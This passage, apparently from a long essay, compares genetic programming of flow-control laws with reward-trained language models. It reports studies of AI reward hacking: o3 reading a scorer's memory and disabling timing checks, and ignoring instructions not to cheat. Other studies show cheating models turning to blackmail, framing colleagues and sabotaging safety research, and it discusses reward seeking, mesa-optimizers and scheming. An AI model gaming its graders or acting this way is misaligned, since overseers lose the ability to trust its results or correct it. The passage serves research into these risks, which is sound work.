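Some of the output is less clear. The swimmer's controller has 244 lines of code, and one of the cylinder laws multiplies every sensor reading by its own learned weight, which makes it closer to a small neural network than to a formula an engineer could interpret. Georgiev and colleagues say that the programs evolved in their main mode of search are not easy to interpret, though the mathematical objects those programs find can be studied. Even so, readable code helped expose the Cloudcast exploit and the missing markers.

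Program search with a language model depends on the evaluator as much as genetic programming does. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but their problems were mathematical and clearly defined. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Soltoggio's argument that the designer still needs to know control theory applies to these experts too. A language model also lets the designer state the intent in words, in addition to the score. This helps, as the hint about the grid of points showed, but an instruction is enforced only if the evaluator checks that the program follows it.

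Program search with a language model drops the small set of operations used for control laws, and with it a safeguard that few people had recognized. A law for the mixing streams of air could only combine wire readings using arithmetic and a few standard functions. It could exploit a badly placed sensor, but it could not open a file, find the evaluator in memory or delete a marker. Programs in a general-purpose language can do all three unless the software around them prevents it. GenProg's programs could too, so this danger comes from the programming language and exists even without a language model.

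A language model also doesn't make its changes at random. Random changes find loopholes only by chance, though they can easily produce a schedule that leaves out most of its transactions. They would rarely produce code that searches for the evaluator's functions, because that takes several lines that are useless separately. A language model can write all those lines in one step. Zhang and colleagues found a higher rate of gaming when they left their detector visible, which suggests that information about the evaluator also affects which changes the model proposes. To measure the effect of using a language model separately from that of the wider choice of operations, researchers could run random mutation and a language model on the same flawed evaluator, in the same programming language, and count the exploits.

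## Networks trained on reward compared with evolved control laws

AlphaEvolve changes programs without changing the language model that writes them, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, and it can have billions of them. The network attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely.

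### How a score changes the weights

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text, and its weights determine how likely each possible next piece is. One way to train it is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a single step. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch, the grader gives every answer a reward, and the update depends on how each answer did compared with the others in its group. In the version described in Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

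A = (r − μ)/σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the weights.

Each answer then pushes each weight w by an amount proportional to

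A × ∂(log p)/∂w

where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. The second factor measures how much a slight increase in w would raise log p.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and either solves a problem or cheats, where the probability of cheating is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = −2, it cheats about 12 percent of the time. If one answer in a group of eight is a cheat and only the cheat passes the tests, an update with a step size of 1 raises w to about −1.67 and the probability to about 16 percent. If later groups contain cheats in proportion to their probability, cheating becomes more likely than solving the problem after about five updates.

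The derivative comes from the network, so the grader can be as much of a black box as the water channel was in genetic programming. The difference between ranks and gradients is also smaller than it sounds. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would change neither the advantages nor a ranking, and *Stabilization of the fluidic pinball with gradient-enriched machine learning control* adds downhill steps to genetic programming. Plain genetic programming lacks the second factor. When a law scores well, the computer can't calculate which part of the formula produced the score, so it mutates a branch at random.

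A gradient update changes a huge number of weights at once, but the useful part of the change may be simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that one dominant pattern in the weight changes accounted for more than 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning.

### Six thousand trials as a yardstick

The search that produced the control law for the water step ran 12 generations of 500 laws, or 6,000 trials with one score each. Most evolved flow-control laws took fewer than 1,000 trials, according to *Machine Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019).

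Training a language model on reward usually takes many more scored answers than the step run had scored attempts. One of the small experiments by Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights for 100 updates, each with 16 questions and eight answers per question. That makes 12,800 scored answers, about twice the number in the step run. The Oakland recipe calls for more than 100,000 problems and 16 to 64 answers to each. A single pass through them would produce at least 1.6 to 6.4 million scored answers, or 270 to 1,070 times the number in the step run.

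Many of these extra trials yield less information than each trial at the water channel did. Sorting 500 laws by a cost function computed from the camera's measurements yields at most about 7.5 bits per law, while a pass-or-fail test of a language model's answer yields at most one bit. Training with a gradient makes better use of this smaller amount of information.

The starting point probably matters more. In the step run, every law in the first generation did worse than no control at all, so the early trials went into finding anything useful. A language model can already write programs when this training begins, and it can often explain what a test is for. Reward then mostly strengthens behavior that the model already shows occasionally. In a toy model by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not spread if none of the possible answers displayed it, however closely it was tied to reward. Geodesic's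 *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect. Genetic programming can add a missing ingredient by mutation, as long as the designer included it in the list of allowed ingredients.

The table compares the step law with two kinds of network. The middle column describes a small network that Pino, Schena and colleagues trained in *Comparative analysis of machine learning methods for active flow control* (2023).

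| | Evolved law for the water step | Network for a cylinder wake | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored trials | 6,000 | Up to 80 | Thousands to millions |
| Information per trial | One cost, used as a rank | 91 rewards | Often one reward per answer |
| Starting point | Random formulas | Untrained network | Network trained on human text |
| Result | Formula with one input | About 68,000 weights that link 5 pressure readings to 4 jets | Up to billions of weights, which can represent the task and the grader |
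| Evaluator | Camera images of real water | Simulated forces | Tests, or another model's judgment |
| Use | Same channel, three flow speeds | Same simulated flow, new starting states | Almost any written request |

Like the language model, the cylinder network was trained on reward, but it resembles the evolved law in almost every other way. It therefore helps separate the effects of training on reward from those of starting with a language model.

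### Both methods on the same flows

Pino and colleagues used genetic programming and reinforcement learning to control three simulated systems. The first was the pair of oscillators that Duriez and colleagues had used. In the second, waves travel along a line and the controller has to cancel them before they reach a target area. In the third, the controller has to reduce the drag on a cylinder using four jets on its surface. For comparison, they also used two simpler optimizers to tune the numbers in a control law of fixed form.

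Their reinforcement learning method trains two networks, one that chooses the commands and one that learns to predict the total reward that will follow a command. The derivative of that prediction shows how to adjust the command, so the law can improve during a trial. On the cylinder, each trial supplied 91 rewards, so the limit of 80 trials gave the network at most about 7,300 numbers to learn from, slightly more than the 6,000 in the step run.

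| Plant | Genetic programming | Reinforcement learning | Better of the two simpler optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators (cost × 1,000, lower is better) | 2.77 ± 1.49 | 2.98 ± 1.37 | 8.96 ± 0.75 |
| Waves (cost ÷ 1,000, lower is better) | 12.06 ± 12.25 | 6.88 ± 0.58 | 7.10 ± 0.32 |
| Cylinder (reward, higher is better) | 7.14 ± 0.86 | 5.66 ± 2.64 | 6.53 ± 0.34 |

Each figure is an average over ten training sessions, and the range is 1.96 standard deviations of the sessions' results. Genetic programming and reinforcement learning tied on the oscillators, though genetic programming used up to 1,200 trials, compared with 100 for reinforcement learning. Genetic programming found a law that acts in short bursts, while the network trained by reinforcement learning pushes steadily back and forth.

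On the waves, genetic programming did far worse than the network and its results varied enormously, partly because its formulas could not include a constant push, while the network's output could. Adding constants helped, but the evolved laws still didn't match the network. On the cylinder, genetic programming had the best average after more than 300 trials.

Pino and colleagues then ran the finished laws from 100 random starting states. On the oscillators, the network's results barely changed. The evolved laws' results varied much more, on both the oscillators and the cylinder, which suggests that these laws had adapted to the single starting state used in the search. Castellanos and colleagues (2022) had avoided this by using several starting states. On the cylinder, the network did worse than a weighted sum of the sensor readings with 20 adjustable numbers.

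A large network trained on reward can also learn a very simple control law. Tang and colleagues had trained a network with more than 65,000 weights for the same cylinder, using over 200 pressure sensors. Pino and colleagues reproduced its commands almost exactly with a weighted sum, so the network had learned a law that would fit in a short formula, although it could have represented far more complicated ones.

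If the cost function leaves out something the designer cares about, a trained network can exploit the omission just as an evolved formula can. On the cylinder, Pino and colleagues subtracted a penalty for lift from the reward, because a controller of either kind could otherwise reduce drag by forcing the flow into a lopsided pattern with high lift.

### Traits that spread without a reward

Selection can make a trait more common even if no grader rewards it. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

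ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

T is the average level of the trait, s is its level in one answer, and ω is the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. The second term covers changes in the trait itself and is zero for any trait that a reader can judge from the finished answer. Suppose 10 percent of answers flatter the user, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.02, so flattery rises to 12 percent. The rise is the same whether flattery earned the rewards or merely accompanied good answers.

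The same arithmetic works for evolved control laws. If 50 of 500 laws contain a useless branch and leave an average of 1.2 offspring each, 60 laws in the next generation would inherit the branch if mutation and crossover didn't add or remove any copies. The second term accounts for those changes.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely predicted changes in how often wrong hints swayed the model. But the equation follows from the definitions and would hold for any trait, so the match mainly shows that they could estimate its terms from a limited number of answers.

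The trait was measured on a fixed set of 512 questions, separate from the training questions. The network uses the same weights for every question, so an update based on one question also changes the answers to others. Evolved control laws don't share weights, so one law's high score doesn't change another's output unless crossover copies part of the first law into the second. Unrewarded traits can therefore spread through a population of control laws only by copying, and a law's behavior on one plant does not change because of a score on another.

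### Gaming the score on new tasks

The research organization METR tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 behaved on programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for graphics chips. Its code searched the running scorer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate.

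METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, which implies at least 30 percent. On one task in the second set, o3 reward hacked in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function in that set, which may explain much of the difference, although the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different. The true rates may be higher, because each of METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

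Evolved programs have used similar exploits, such as deleting answer files in GenProg and borrowing the evaluator's functions in Cloudcast. But o3 could also recognize what it was doing. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, adding instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat had almost no effect in 20 runs of each wording. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 still planned to game the score in 14 of 20 runs.

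Later models have also ignored such instructions. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, a news article about a more recent METR study, describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole after a programmer had told it not to use workarounds. An evolved control law has no equivalent of this behavior, because it has no input for instructions and no way to report on its plans. An engineer who dislikes the law's behavior has to change J, the available operations or the trial.

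METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. It infers that the model learned to cheat during training and that this behavior carried over to similar tasks. In a programming task that contained no stored answers, o3 often wrote code to read them as if they existed, which supports this inference. But METR had not trained o3 and could not compare it with a version that had never been rewarded for cheating.

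Evolved laws carry behavior over to new conditions. For example, the law for two mixing streams of air slowed its pulses when the air slowed down. A law that had evolved to game its score would carry that behavior over too, but only as the same response to the same readings. In another house, the heating rule that sends all the hot water to the radiator under the hall thermometer would open the same numbered valve, which would help its score only if the radiator on that valve happened to be near the thermometer. By contrast, o3 looked for a different loophole in each task in METR's tests.

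### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Stronger evidence for carryover comes from an experiment in which researchers controlled the training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks with tests they could exploit. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals.

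Jose and Stastny replicated the effect with the language model Llama-3.3-70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs failed. The prompt hinted at ways to pass anyway, such as ending the program before the tests ran. After only 24 training updates, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. As a control, the researchers trained other models on a version with the loopholes closed.

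They then placed the models in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors it. In another, it could invent a rule violation and frame a colleague. An automated auditor also looked for other kinds of misconduct. On a combined scale where higher means worse, the five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to.

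The wording of the prompt made a large difference to whether cheating spread to other misconduct. In some runs, Jose and Stastny told the models in the prompt that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained in these runs also cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so this approach may not work on every model.

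The researchers also tried to change the model's view of reward hacking before the reward training, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. It also learned to cheat sooner, usually within 10 to 15 updates, and its four runs ended with higher misconduct scores, from 0.37 to 0.55. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between cheating and bad behavior that the model already had. They did not establish this directly, but the result shows that the effects of the same reward training can spread further in one model than in another.

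Useful traits can also spread. OpenAI reports that a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behavior in unrelated areas and when scored by graders not used in its training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied four test environments in which models learned tricks such as copying text to please an automatic metric or changing an exposed score. Some of these shortcuts, but not all, spread through further training. In some cases the model's normal performance stayed the same or improved, which would have hidden the problem from anyone who looked only at the score.

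Evolved control laws appear to have no counterpart to this spread. The search run by Koza's group used only the numbers in the cost function, so telling the computer that violent control commands were welcome or forbidden would not have changed the result. Their controller also output only a voltage, so it could wear out an actuator, but there was no other kind of behavior for the problem to spread to.

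### Working for the grader's approval

A model can game its score without any notion of being scored. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of an AI-controlled boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking but not reward seeking, which Meinke defines as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Reward seeking also occurs without reward hacking, as when a model considers faking a test result but decides against it because a grader might notice. The evolved exploits are all like the boat's, in that they involve reward hacking without reward seeking.

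Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for reward seeking. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents about who prefers which programming style. In one set, the grader prefers a certain style and users prefer its opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and computed

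gap = R(grader prefers the style) − R(users prefer the style)

where R is the share of programs written in that style. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader, and a negative one means that it follows the users. Setting the two against each other matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

To check the method, the team applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

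They then tested four versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew during the run, while preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

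In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

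Each percentage comes from about 300 runs. In the early version, both sets of documents also made broken promises much less common than before. Højmark and colleagues think that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points.

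*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on reward, and did not find the same effect. This was a course project on a single model, but it shows that the o3 result may not be typical.

Højmark and colleagues cite related signs in newer models, reported in system cards, which Anthropic publishes about its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed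 and its training reward fell. This last finding is the most informative because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

One explanation for the growth of reward seeking is the variety of training tasks. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick. Each trick can earn rewards in only 1 percent of trials, but a habit of working out what the grader checks could earn rewards in every trial. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety lets reward seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure such pressures in real training runs, so that researchers can compare explanations quantitatively.

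In genetic programming, scoring each law under several conditions also favors whatever works in all of them, but a short formula cannot work out what a grader checks.

The test by Højmark and colleagues would give a gap of zero for any evolved control law in the flow experiments, because documents about J cannot change what the law does. The law for the water step is the hardest case, because its only input, the area of backward flow, was also the main part of its score. But even that law would still have shrunk the area if the team had decided after the search that a larger one was better.

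Among evolved programs, the closest match is Ofria's self-copying programs, which behaved differently when they were being tested. When Ofria changed the test, the programs needed new mutations and more selection to evolve another way past it. By contrast, after training on documents about its grader, the late version of o3 changed how often it broke a promise, without receiving any reward for the change.

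The small networks of Pino and colleagues were trained with rewards and gradients, but they would also have a gap of zero because their only inputs were readings from the plant. Reward seeking therefore seems to depend less on gradients than on whether a network already has a concept of graders and can learn what a particular grader rewards.

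## Whether search over programs would produce programs with goals of their own

A search could turn up a program with a goal other than the score, which might score well in the trials and do something else afterward. This would be more serious than a trained model that tries to please its grader, because that model is at least working toward the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave an influential account of how this could happen.

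"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. An LQG controller isn't one either, because the engineer minimizes J beforehand and the finished law only multiplies estimated states by fixed numbers.

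A heating controller with a goal in this sense would use a model of the house to predict the results of many boiler schedules, score each one for comfort and fuel, and follow the best. Engineers build such controllers on purpose, using a method called model predictive control. An internal goal is therefore not harmful in itself, but the worry is that a search could produce one that nobody chose. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned program that is itself an optimizer. Its objective can differ from the score that the outer search used to select it.

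### The argument and its purest case

The argument for expecting unwanted goals has four premises:

- The search covers a space that contains programs that pursue goals.
- Some of these programs have unwanted goals but score as well as the program the designer intended.
- The search can reach them.
- They behave differently from the intended program outside the trials.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent gets the same reward whether its goal is to reach the door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second goal would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door. A controller that competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions is usually more dangerous than one that merely breaks down.

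All four premises come closest to holding in Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that no computer can run. It considers every possible program, keeps those whose output matches the data so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The weights before any data arrive are called the universal prior. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that some heavily weighted programs would contain agents. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that a universe with simple laws takes very few bits to specify, and that inhabitants with preferences would probably evolve in some such universes. The inhabitants might work out that someone elsewhere could be using their universe to make predictions. They could then produce correct predictions for as long as necessary before changing one that mattered.

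Critics doubt that the inhabitants could do this. One objection in the discussion under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* is that the inhabitants can't know which features of their world the program prints as its output. Christiano replies that they could write to many possible outputs at once. He adds that the alternative, a program that simply predicts what a camera records, also needs extra length to specify where in the universe the camera is.

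*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 essay, finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but lists many requirements for it to hold. The simulated universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly and have enormous computing power to spare, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes. The essay tentatively concludes that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

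For real searches, the limit on running time matters more than any of these details. A control law on the Orléans ramp had about a millisecond to compute each command. A program that first had to simulate a universe until life evolved could not produce a command in that time. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior in training, Carlsmith (2023) calls the relevance of the universal prior to current neural networks "extremely unclear".

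### Why an evolved formula has no room to plan

The argument's first premise does not hold for control laws found by genetic programming. A typical evolved law takes the current readings, performs each operation once and returns a command. It does not compare the predicted results of different commands, which it would have to do to pursue a goal in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues.

A short formula can just about make one such comparison. Suppose that switching the boiler on warms the hall by 1 degree over the next few minutes, and that s₁ is the number of degrees by which the hall is too cold. The squared error will be (s₁ − 1)² with the boiler on and s₁² with it off. A law could compute both and switch the boiler on if the second is larger. But

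s₁² − (s₁ − 1)² = 2s₁ − 1

so this law switches the boiler on whenever the hall is more than half a degree too cold. It is a thermostat, and J would be the same for the long version and the short one.

Planning further ahead soon makes a formula without loops too long. Ten on-or-off decisions in a row allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, and a formula that compared them one by one would have to contain every calculation separately. Li and colleagues capped their laws at 100 operations.

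The cap also limits running time, because each operation runs only once. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short programs to favor optimizers, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses, but they expect pressure for fast programs to work against optimizers, since searching takes time. Pressure for short programs can't favor optimizers among formulas without loops, because such formulas can't express a search compactly.

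Even if the allowed operations could express a planner, genetic programming would have trouble reaching one. A planner needs a model of the plant, a way to generate plans, an objective and a step that picks the best plan. A law with half of these parts would usually score no better than a law with none, so tournaments would not favor it. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Search by small improvements needs a path along which the score rises fairly steadily. Idle code could carry unfinished parts for a while, but selection would not protect them from mutation.

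The other two premises do hold for evolved laws if "goals" is replaced by "behavior". For example, the evolved law for the water step scored the same as the 1-hertz timer at the speed used in the search, but the timer did far worse at other speeds. Programs with equal scores can therefore behave very differently later, even if they have no goals. Ofria's self-copying programs also had no goals, yet they behaved differently when tested, so behaving differently under test is weak evidence of a goal.

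### What memory, loops and larger programs would change

Some evolved laws, such as the pinball law that used a delayed reading, had a little memory. Designers could supply more by letting a law's registers keep their contents between readings. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to make learned optimizers more likely, because it lets a program save intermediate results and continue a long calculation later. But memory isn't enough, since a Kalman filter stores its estimate of the plant's state and doesn't choose anything.

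Loops probably matter more, because the same few lines of code can then evaluate a thousand plans. Larger programs have room for a model of the plant. Program search with a language model allows all of these. The Cloudcast programs that used the evaluator to choose among plans came close to the definition of an optimizer, but they optimized the evaluator's own objective, so this was a gap in the rules and not a new goal. The flow-control study with coding agents banned control laws that copied the simulator to look ahead, which excluded the most obvious kind of planner.

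The task also affects whether planning pays. Hubinger and colleagues describe a toy model in which a program faces N situations that each need different behavior. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The outer search has P bits to spend. Building a program that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits, and the rest goes into tuning the program's responses, spread over all N situations. Each situation then receives

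(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose each bit of internal search takes 50 bits to build. With 10 situations, those 50 bits could instead provide 5 bits of tuning for each, so building a planner is a worse use of them. With 1,000 situations, they would provide only 0.05 bits of tuning for each, and a planner is far better. Many of the flow searches ran at a single speed, which puts N, the number of situations, close to 1. However, the model overstates the need for planning because it assumes that the situations have nothing in common. For example, the law for the mixing streams also worked in slower air because the vortices reached its sensors later.

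### The same premises for trained networks

A neural network's size is weak evidence of whether it plans. For example, the large network that Tang and colleagues trained for the cylinder had learned little more than a weighted sum of its sensor readings.

Language models, by contrast, have room for planning, and the text they write before answering serves as memory. They have also learned from human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. Hubinger and colleagues expected that learning to predict humans would make optimizers more likely, because a system that can reason about someone else's planning can probably use the same machinery to plan. The plans that o3 wrote for gaming its tests are strong evidence that some trained networks can pursue a goal within a task, but they don't show that one stable goal guides a model's behavior in every task. Carlsmith assumes that the AI systems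 in question are goal-directed, and acknowledges that this assumption is not innocuous.

Carlsmith focuses on what he calls schemers, models that perform well in training to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the period that training rewards, and conclude that a high reward now will help. Almost any long-term goal could then produce the same high score. A model whose final goal is the reward itself is not a schemer, so the experiments on reward seeking in o3 concern a related possibility rather than scheming itself.

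It is less clear whether training can reach a schemer. Gradient training changes a network in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the reward, and a model that is slightly more of a schemer may not get more reward. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection to the idea that training would create long-term goals because they motivate good performance, but not a decisive one, since people have had similar, mistaken intuitions that eyes could not evolve. Long-term goals might also arise as a side effect of other training, but then training would penalize them whenever they led the model to give up immediate reward.

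### Counting the goals that would score well

The best-known argument that training would select schemers is a counting argument. If training rewards collecting gold coins, an honest model has to value gold coins or something very close to them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or almost anything else, and collect coins only to get through training. So there are many more possible schemers than honest models, and training will probably produce a schemer.

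Carlsmith doubts this strict version. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but factories still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one. If each step of training could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version, on which many routes lead to scheming, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He calls this version unprincipled and informal.

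*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers the counting argument with a parody. Networks trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learn to add, even though almost all functions that fit those examples get nearly all of the other 99,999,008 problems wrong. Counting functions would wrongly predict that the networks fail on new problems. Goldstein and colleagues, however, deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. In weight space, these were often near an ordinary network that got 98.5 percent of new cases right.

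The parody is a strong reply to the strict version because it shows that training is not equally likely to produce every function that fits the data. It is weaker against the hazy version. Success on new addition problems shows that training favors networks that keep giving right answers, but a schemer would also give right answers on new problems of the same kind for as long as it saw an advantage in doing so. Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1 percent or less therefore needs more support than the parody provides.

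They also dispute that an AI's behavior comes from a separate inner goal. Their example is a hospital planner that generates possible plans with a language model and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. Searching harder would lead it to plans that fool the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than to blackmailing the hospital. This shows that an inner score need not produce coherent pursuit of a goal, but not that it never can, since a model predictive controller with a good model does pursue its inner objective.

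The result of a counting argument also depends on how one counts the possibilities. The post *Counting arguments in AI safety*, from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which compares a random chord of a circle with the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer is 1/3 if one picks its endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. The answers differ because "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. The post recommends studying how training selects a model instead of counting goals.

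One reader replied that friendly goals would fill only a tiny part of almost any reasonable space. The post's author answered that most DNA sequences that could build a brain at least as clever as a mouse's would build no legs, but evolution reliably produces clever animals with legs. The author agrees that this kind of counting provides some evidence, but the example of legs shows that a selection process can easily outweigh it. Nobody yet knows whether training selects for harmless goals as reliably as evolution selected for legs.

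### Why simple functions turn up so often

Genetic programming shows how much the frequency of a behavior depends on whether one counts programs or distinct functions. Suppose that in the five-line control laws with 720 possible forms per line, one of the four registers a line can write to holds the command, which starts at zero. A random list then has a (3/4)⁵, or about 24 percent, chance of never writing to that register. All of these lists are the same law, which does nothing, so that law makes up nearly a quarter of all lists but is only one of a vast number of distinct functions. A law that needed five particular lines in a particular order would turn up about once in 190 trillion lists.

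This is a case of simplicity bias, which Dingle, Camargo and Louis described in 2018. They considered procedures that turn an input, such as a program, into an output, such as the function it computes. For many of these, the probability P(x) that a random input produces the output x has a ceiling of about

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

where K(x) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants for the procedure. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling by the same factor, so complex outputs are rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports that the formula works well for the folding of RNA molecules, systems of differential equations and a model of financial trading.

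The procedure has to be simple, and there must be many more inputs than outputs. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet both conditions. The input is a setting of all the weights, the output is the function the network computes, and a huge number of settings give the same function. Mingard and colleagues found in 2021 that gradient training tends to find roughly the same functions as drawing random weights and keeping the networks that fit the data. Most of training's preference for simple functions may therefore come from the way weights map to functions.

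The formula gives only an upper bound on an output's probability, so simple outputs can be rare too, as *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) points out. That paper and *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) both say that nobody fully understands which systems show the bias. Also, neither search starts fresh at every step. After the first generation, genetic programming builds new laws from ones that have already won tournaments, and bloat can lengthen a law's expression while its function stays simple. A language model trained on reward starts from weights shaped by human text, which are far from random.

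### What a preference for simplicity says about goals

The counting argument for overfitting fails because of simplicity bias. Addition is one of an astronomical number of functions, but because it is simple, a relatively large share of the weight settings that fit the examples compute it.

The simplest function that fits the training data need not be the intended one. A comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed this. The result supports both sides. Training found an unintended rule that fitted the original levels as well as the intended one but failed outside them. However, a little variety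 in the levels was enough for the agent to learn the intended behavior instead of some stranger rule that also fitted. A schemer would be harder to remove in this way, because it would collect the coin wherever the trainers put it.

The results on simplicity bias also concern functions, meaning which output goes with each input. A goal, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term, is part of how a program computes its outputs. The two versions of the heating law that switches on at half a degree compute the same function, but only one compares two plans. Knowing that training favors simple functions therefore isn't enough to determine which method a network uses.

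Arguments about the simplicity of methods have been made on both sides. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a route through one long maze can take more space to write down than a procedure that solves any maze, so a preference for short programs could produce a general planner even if training included only one maze. Another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that "has some goal or other" is a shorter specification than "has the goal of being helpful".

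On the other hand, a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the impression it wants to give, which takes extra computation. Belrose and Pope add that networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when subtle cues suggest that it can get away with misbehaving. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often too vague about what the word means. Hubinger, for example, uses it to refer to the length of an algorithm's code, which differs from both smoothness and running time. Simplicity is weak evidence either way until researchers can measure which of these properties training favors in large networks.

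### The dispute over biological evolution

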